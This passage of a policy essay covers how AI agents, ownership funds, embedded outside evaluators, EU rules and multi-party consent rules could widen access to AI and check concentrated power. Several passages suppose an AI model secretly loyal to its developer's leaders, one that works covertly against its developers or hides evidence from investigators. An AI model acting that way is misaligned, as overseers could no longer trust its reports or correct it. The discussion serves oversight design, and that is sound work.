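Ownership through a public fund doesn't necessarily give people much control either. If the fund held half of OpenAI's voting shares and the president controlled those votes, the president could choose the company's directors and perhaps decide whom its models served. If the shares had no votes, citizens would again have income without control. Anthropic's fund would be wholly owned by Anthropic, so the people it paid would have no say in the company.

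A government that owns part of a company also has a reason to protect it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee with a personal stake in the teams creates "a whole host of problems". A large fine for a dangerous model would reduce the value of the public's shares, and stricter safety rules might reduce everyone's dividend. Norway limits this problem by buying small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, but a country that wanted a large share of its own AI industry couldn't do the same. Its citizens could elect an independent board to manage the fund, but the government might still be lenient with companies that paid its voters.

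## Proposals to widen access and check those who hold the most capable AI

Some proposals would give everyone an adequate AI agent, because a dividend doesn't make anyone's agent better at bargaining. Others would restrain presidents and chief executives, whom a dividend doesn't stop from misusing a model that nobody else has. A country could do either without the other. Even if every citizen had an adequate agent, for example, a company's leaders could still have a hundred thousand better ones.

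To test the proposals for the floor, suppose Ana is buying a $20,000 car and the dealer's AI agent is better than hers. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, buyers with weak agents lost at most 2 per cent. If Ana loses that much, she overpays by $400.

### A guaranteed agent

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, compares a guaranteed AI agent to a public defender, the lawyer the state provides to a defendant who can't afford one. Governments or charities would pay for a basic agent for people on low incomes. Alternatively, the state could give people vouchers and let them choose a provider, as Sweden does with schools. Krier would make the vouchers generous for healthcare, education and democratic decisions, but not for parking disputes. Because officials would have to decide what counts as essential, he also suggests giving everyone some computing power to use as they like.

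Giving every American a basic AI agent needn't be expensive. If each agent cost $5 a month, the total would be about $20 billion a year, or half a per cent of the cost of a basic income of $1,000 a month.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "universal basic agency". Under it, access to an agent counts as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, though some could still have better ones. They leave open whether the state should run the agent or subsidise private ones, and warn that a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. A state-run agent would also have a conflict of interest when a citizen used it to appeal against a tax bill.

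Vouchers avoid that conflict, but they work only if people can tell good agents from bad ones. The people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice that their agents were weaker, so a public body would have to test agents and publish the results. It could also offer a good open-weight model itself.

If Ana had no agent before, a basic one could get her a discount and prevent blunders such as going over her budget. Her $400 loss is harder to prevent, because it depends on the dealer's agent as well as her own, and the dealer can upgrade too. In five years, an agent that meets a fixed standard will still be able to explain a contract, but it may be far worse at bargaining than the agents it faces.

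Public research could also improve basic agents. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives", which could cheaply negotiate for them and verify the other side's promises.

### Credentials and disclosure

A marketplace could match agents of similar ability, as some chess tournaments group players by rating. An independent tester would issue each agent a digital certificate showing its class, and the dealer could bargain with Ana only through an agent in the same class as hers. Developers would probably pay for the tests and pass the cost on to customers. If the classes were accurate, Ana would keep most of her $400 without needing a better agent.

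Some of the technology exists. Pattison and colleagues describe how extending the login standards that websites already use could let an agent prove who authorised it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make such identity checks cheaper and new kinds of markets possible. But proving whom an agent works for doesn't show how well it bargains. Even an agent in the right class might know what the dealer's last thousand customers paid. And a dealer has no reason to join a market that removes its advantage, unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

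A simpler rule would make the dealer disclose which model represents it. Ana could then get a second quote or ask to deal with a person. But if she also had to disclose her model, the dealer might hold out for more once it learned that her model was weak. A fairer rule would make businesses name their models and require consumers' agents to prove only that they are authorised.

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, propose another kind of disclosure. When an AI system models a particular person's mind and may act in that person's name, they want any message or commitment it produces to be labelled. With a label, the dealer would know that an offer came from Ana's agent and not from Ana. The label wouldn't get her a better price, but it might help if the agent had promised something she never would have.

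### Open access and the right to refuse

Interoperability rules would let Ana's agent deal with more sellers. Pattison and colleagues argue that if a person may use a website, their agent should normally be able to use it for them. They would let a platform restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm such as fraud or overload, but not to protect its own agent from competition. Platforms would bear much of the cost. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question can cause 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor.

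This could help Ana more than a better agent would. In the earlier car dealer figures, the best of ten quotes is about $770 below the average. Even after losing $400 because her agent is weak, she pays $370 less than someone with a strong agent and only one quote. Sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare, for example by adding compulsory extras. Shahidi and colleagues list both congestion and obscured prices among the likely problems.

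American law does little to open platforms to agents. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help competitors, so a platform can usually turn away a rival's agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might be able to act if a website sold customers full access and then secretly slowed their agents. Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026, but it isn't law.

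Some people won't want an agent. Bonagiri and colleagues propose a "refusal floor", which would let people decline these systems without losing access to work, education, care or public services. Organisations would have to keep enough staff to serve them, and customers and taxpayers would pay for it. If the rule also covered shops, Ana could insist on dealing with a person or paying a posted price. This wouldn't help her much if the posted price were $1,000 higher, so the law would have to limit such differences. Refusing an agent also wouldn't stop the dealer from using AI to predict how much she would pay.

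### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access.

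Anthropic began with METR in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got office space, company computers and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio needs approval to publish.

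OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Transluce's project lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since most employees can talk to a colleague without permission.

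Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Money can also compromise evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for its evaluations and also runs a joint business group with it. Still, six people inside the building can discover things that a regulator who reads only published reports would miss, and Anthropic would attract suspicion if it threw them out.

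### What the accord and the laws require

The evaluators also help the companies meet their commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies that signed the accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord sets no legal penalty for breaking this pledge. Illinois has made audits compulsory, but only from 2028.

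The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order a model off the European market.

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Unsafe models and weak safeguards |
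| White House accord | Voluntary | Weak safety controls |
| Illinois audit law | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Catastrophic accidents and misuse |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Binding, with fines | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |

None of these measures is meant mainly to stop a company's leaders or a government from using AI to gain power. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". If OpenAI's leaders had secretly trained a model to favour them, the model would be doing what they intended, so this test might not catch it.

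The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so the Commission could try to apply it to concentrated power. But a coup might involve AI used only for military or national security purposes, which the EU's rules exempt, or a model that a company uses internally and never sells, which the rules may not cover.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, propose rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. If their task were extended, auditors who already check whether outsiders can tamper with a model could also check whether the company's chief executive can.

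### Measures against concentrated power

Competition law helps by preserving rivals that could resist a company with dangerous ambitions. Governments can block a merger between two leading developers or punish a company for unfairly excluding competitors. But a company that gets far ahead by doing better research usually breaks no competition law, and the law doesn't restrain a president at all. Competition law can also hinder safety, because an agreement between competitors to slow AI development may be illegal.

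Developers can also publish rules on whom their models obey. Krier suggests that an agent should follow its user's wishes within the provider's rules, and that both the wishes and the rules should be subject to the law. This works well against a customer who asks for help with fraud, but less well when the provider or the government is abusing its power. Anthropic addresses part of this problem in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and not all its specialised ones, and the company can rewrite it. Outsiders need to check which rules the most capable internal models actually follow.

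A developer could require several people's consent for sensitive internal uses. For example, nobody could remove a model's refusals or exempt an account from monitoring unless the head of security, a board member and an outside evaluator all agreed. If each wrongly approved one improper request in five, and they decided independently, all three would approve fewer than one in a hundred. But if the chief executive can fire two of them, the evaluator may be the only real check. The rule would also slow urgent work, so it should cover only a short list of actions.

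Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that formal checks miss. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers, defined as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee who discovers that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be protected. A better law would explicitly cover reports of hidden loyalties and secret exemptions from monitoring. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. This would also help, because an employee is unlikely to accuse a boss who chose them for the interview.

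Oversight bodies will also need capable AI. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their admission that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A parliament or court investigating thousands of agents would have the same problem. It would need models as good as the developer's, preferably from a rival company, since a model with a hidden loyalty might conceal evidence against its maker.

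Another proposal, from Bonagiri and colleagues, is to limit how many powerful agents institutions can use in areas such as politics and employment. A lobbying firm then couldn't flood a public consultation with 100,000 submissions. The limit would need reliable credentials, or the firm could pretend that its agents belonged to thousands of separate people. Sharp and colleagues also warn that caps on agents could hold back innovation.

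### Dispersal or central control

Giving more people and organisations access to capable AI makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest, but it also gives more people the means to do serious harm. Suppose a model can help design a deadly virus, and each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it for an attack. With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1 per cent a year. With ten million, at least one attempt a year is almost certain. If one government controls the model instead and has a 1 per cent chance each year of using it to end democracy, the chance of that happening within 30 years is about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why very wide access and control by a single government are both dangerous.

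Krier makes a strong case for dispersing AI. A central planner can't know what millions of people want, but their own AI agents could learn it and bargain for them. If a factory wanted to increase its pollution, the agents of 10,000 residents could quickly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting it. Krier also argues that a society with millions of separate agents can learn from their failures, whereas the failure of a single centralised AI could be catastrophic. Abuse is also easier to correct when AI is dispersed, because people can leave a bad provider if there are others, while a ruler who controls the only powerful AI can use it to stop anyone from ending the abuse.

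The case for central control is strongest where a single attack could do irreversible harm. Amodei argued in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of national strategic importance, and that biological risks might soon follow. One attacker could release a virus long before everyone had a vaccine. A central authority could also end the competition that pushes companies and armies to replace people with AI.

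Krier accepts part of this argument. Agents can't bargain with someone who wants to release a virus, so he would have the state prohibit such uses and leave most other matters to people and markets. This eases the conflict considerably, because Ana's agent can negotiate for a car without knowing how to make a virus. Governments could let everyone have AI that is good at law, teaching and bargaining, and restrict only the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic already does something similar by selling the same model with and without certain safeguards.

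An ability can be restricted to a few users without putting one person in control of it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization inspects both and reviews their research. A similar arrangement for dangerous AI could give a few rival institutions access and require outside consent for certain uses. It would be less secure, because people can copy a model far more easily than a virus. Control is imperfect even for viruses. Canadian scientists reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

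The compromise also works less well for general abilities that are dangerous mainly in large quantities. A filter can block questions about viruses, but it can't block strategy or persuasion without also blocking everyday uses by businesses and political parties. AI research is harder still. If everyone could run 30,000 research agents, many more people could build dangerous models, but if only one company could, it might get too far ahead for anyone to stop. So several developers would have to keep this ability, and each would need evaluators it couldn't dismiss.
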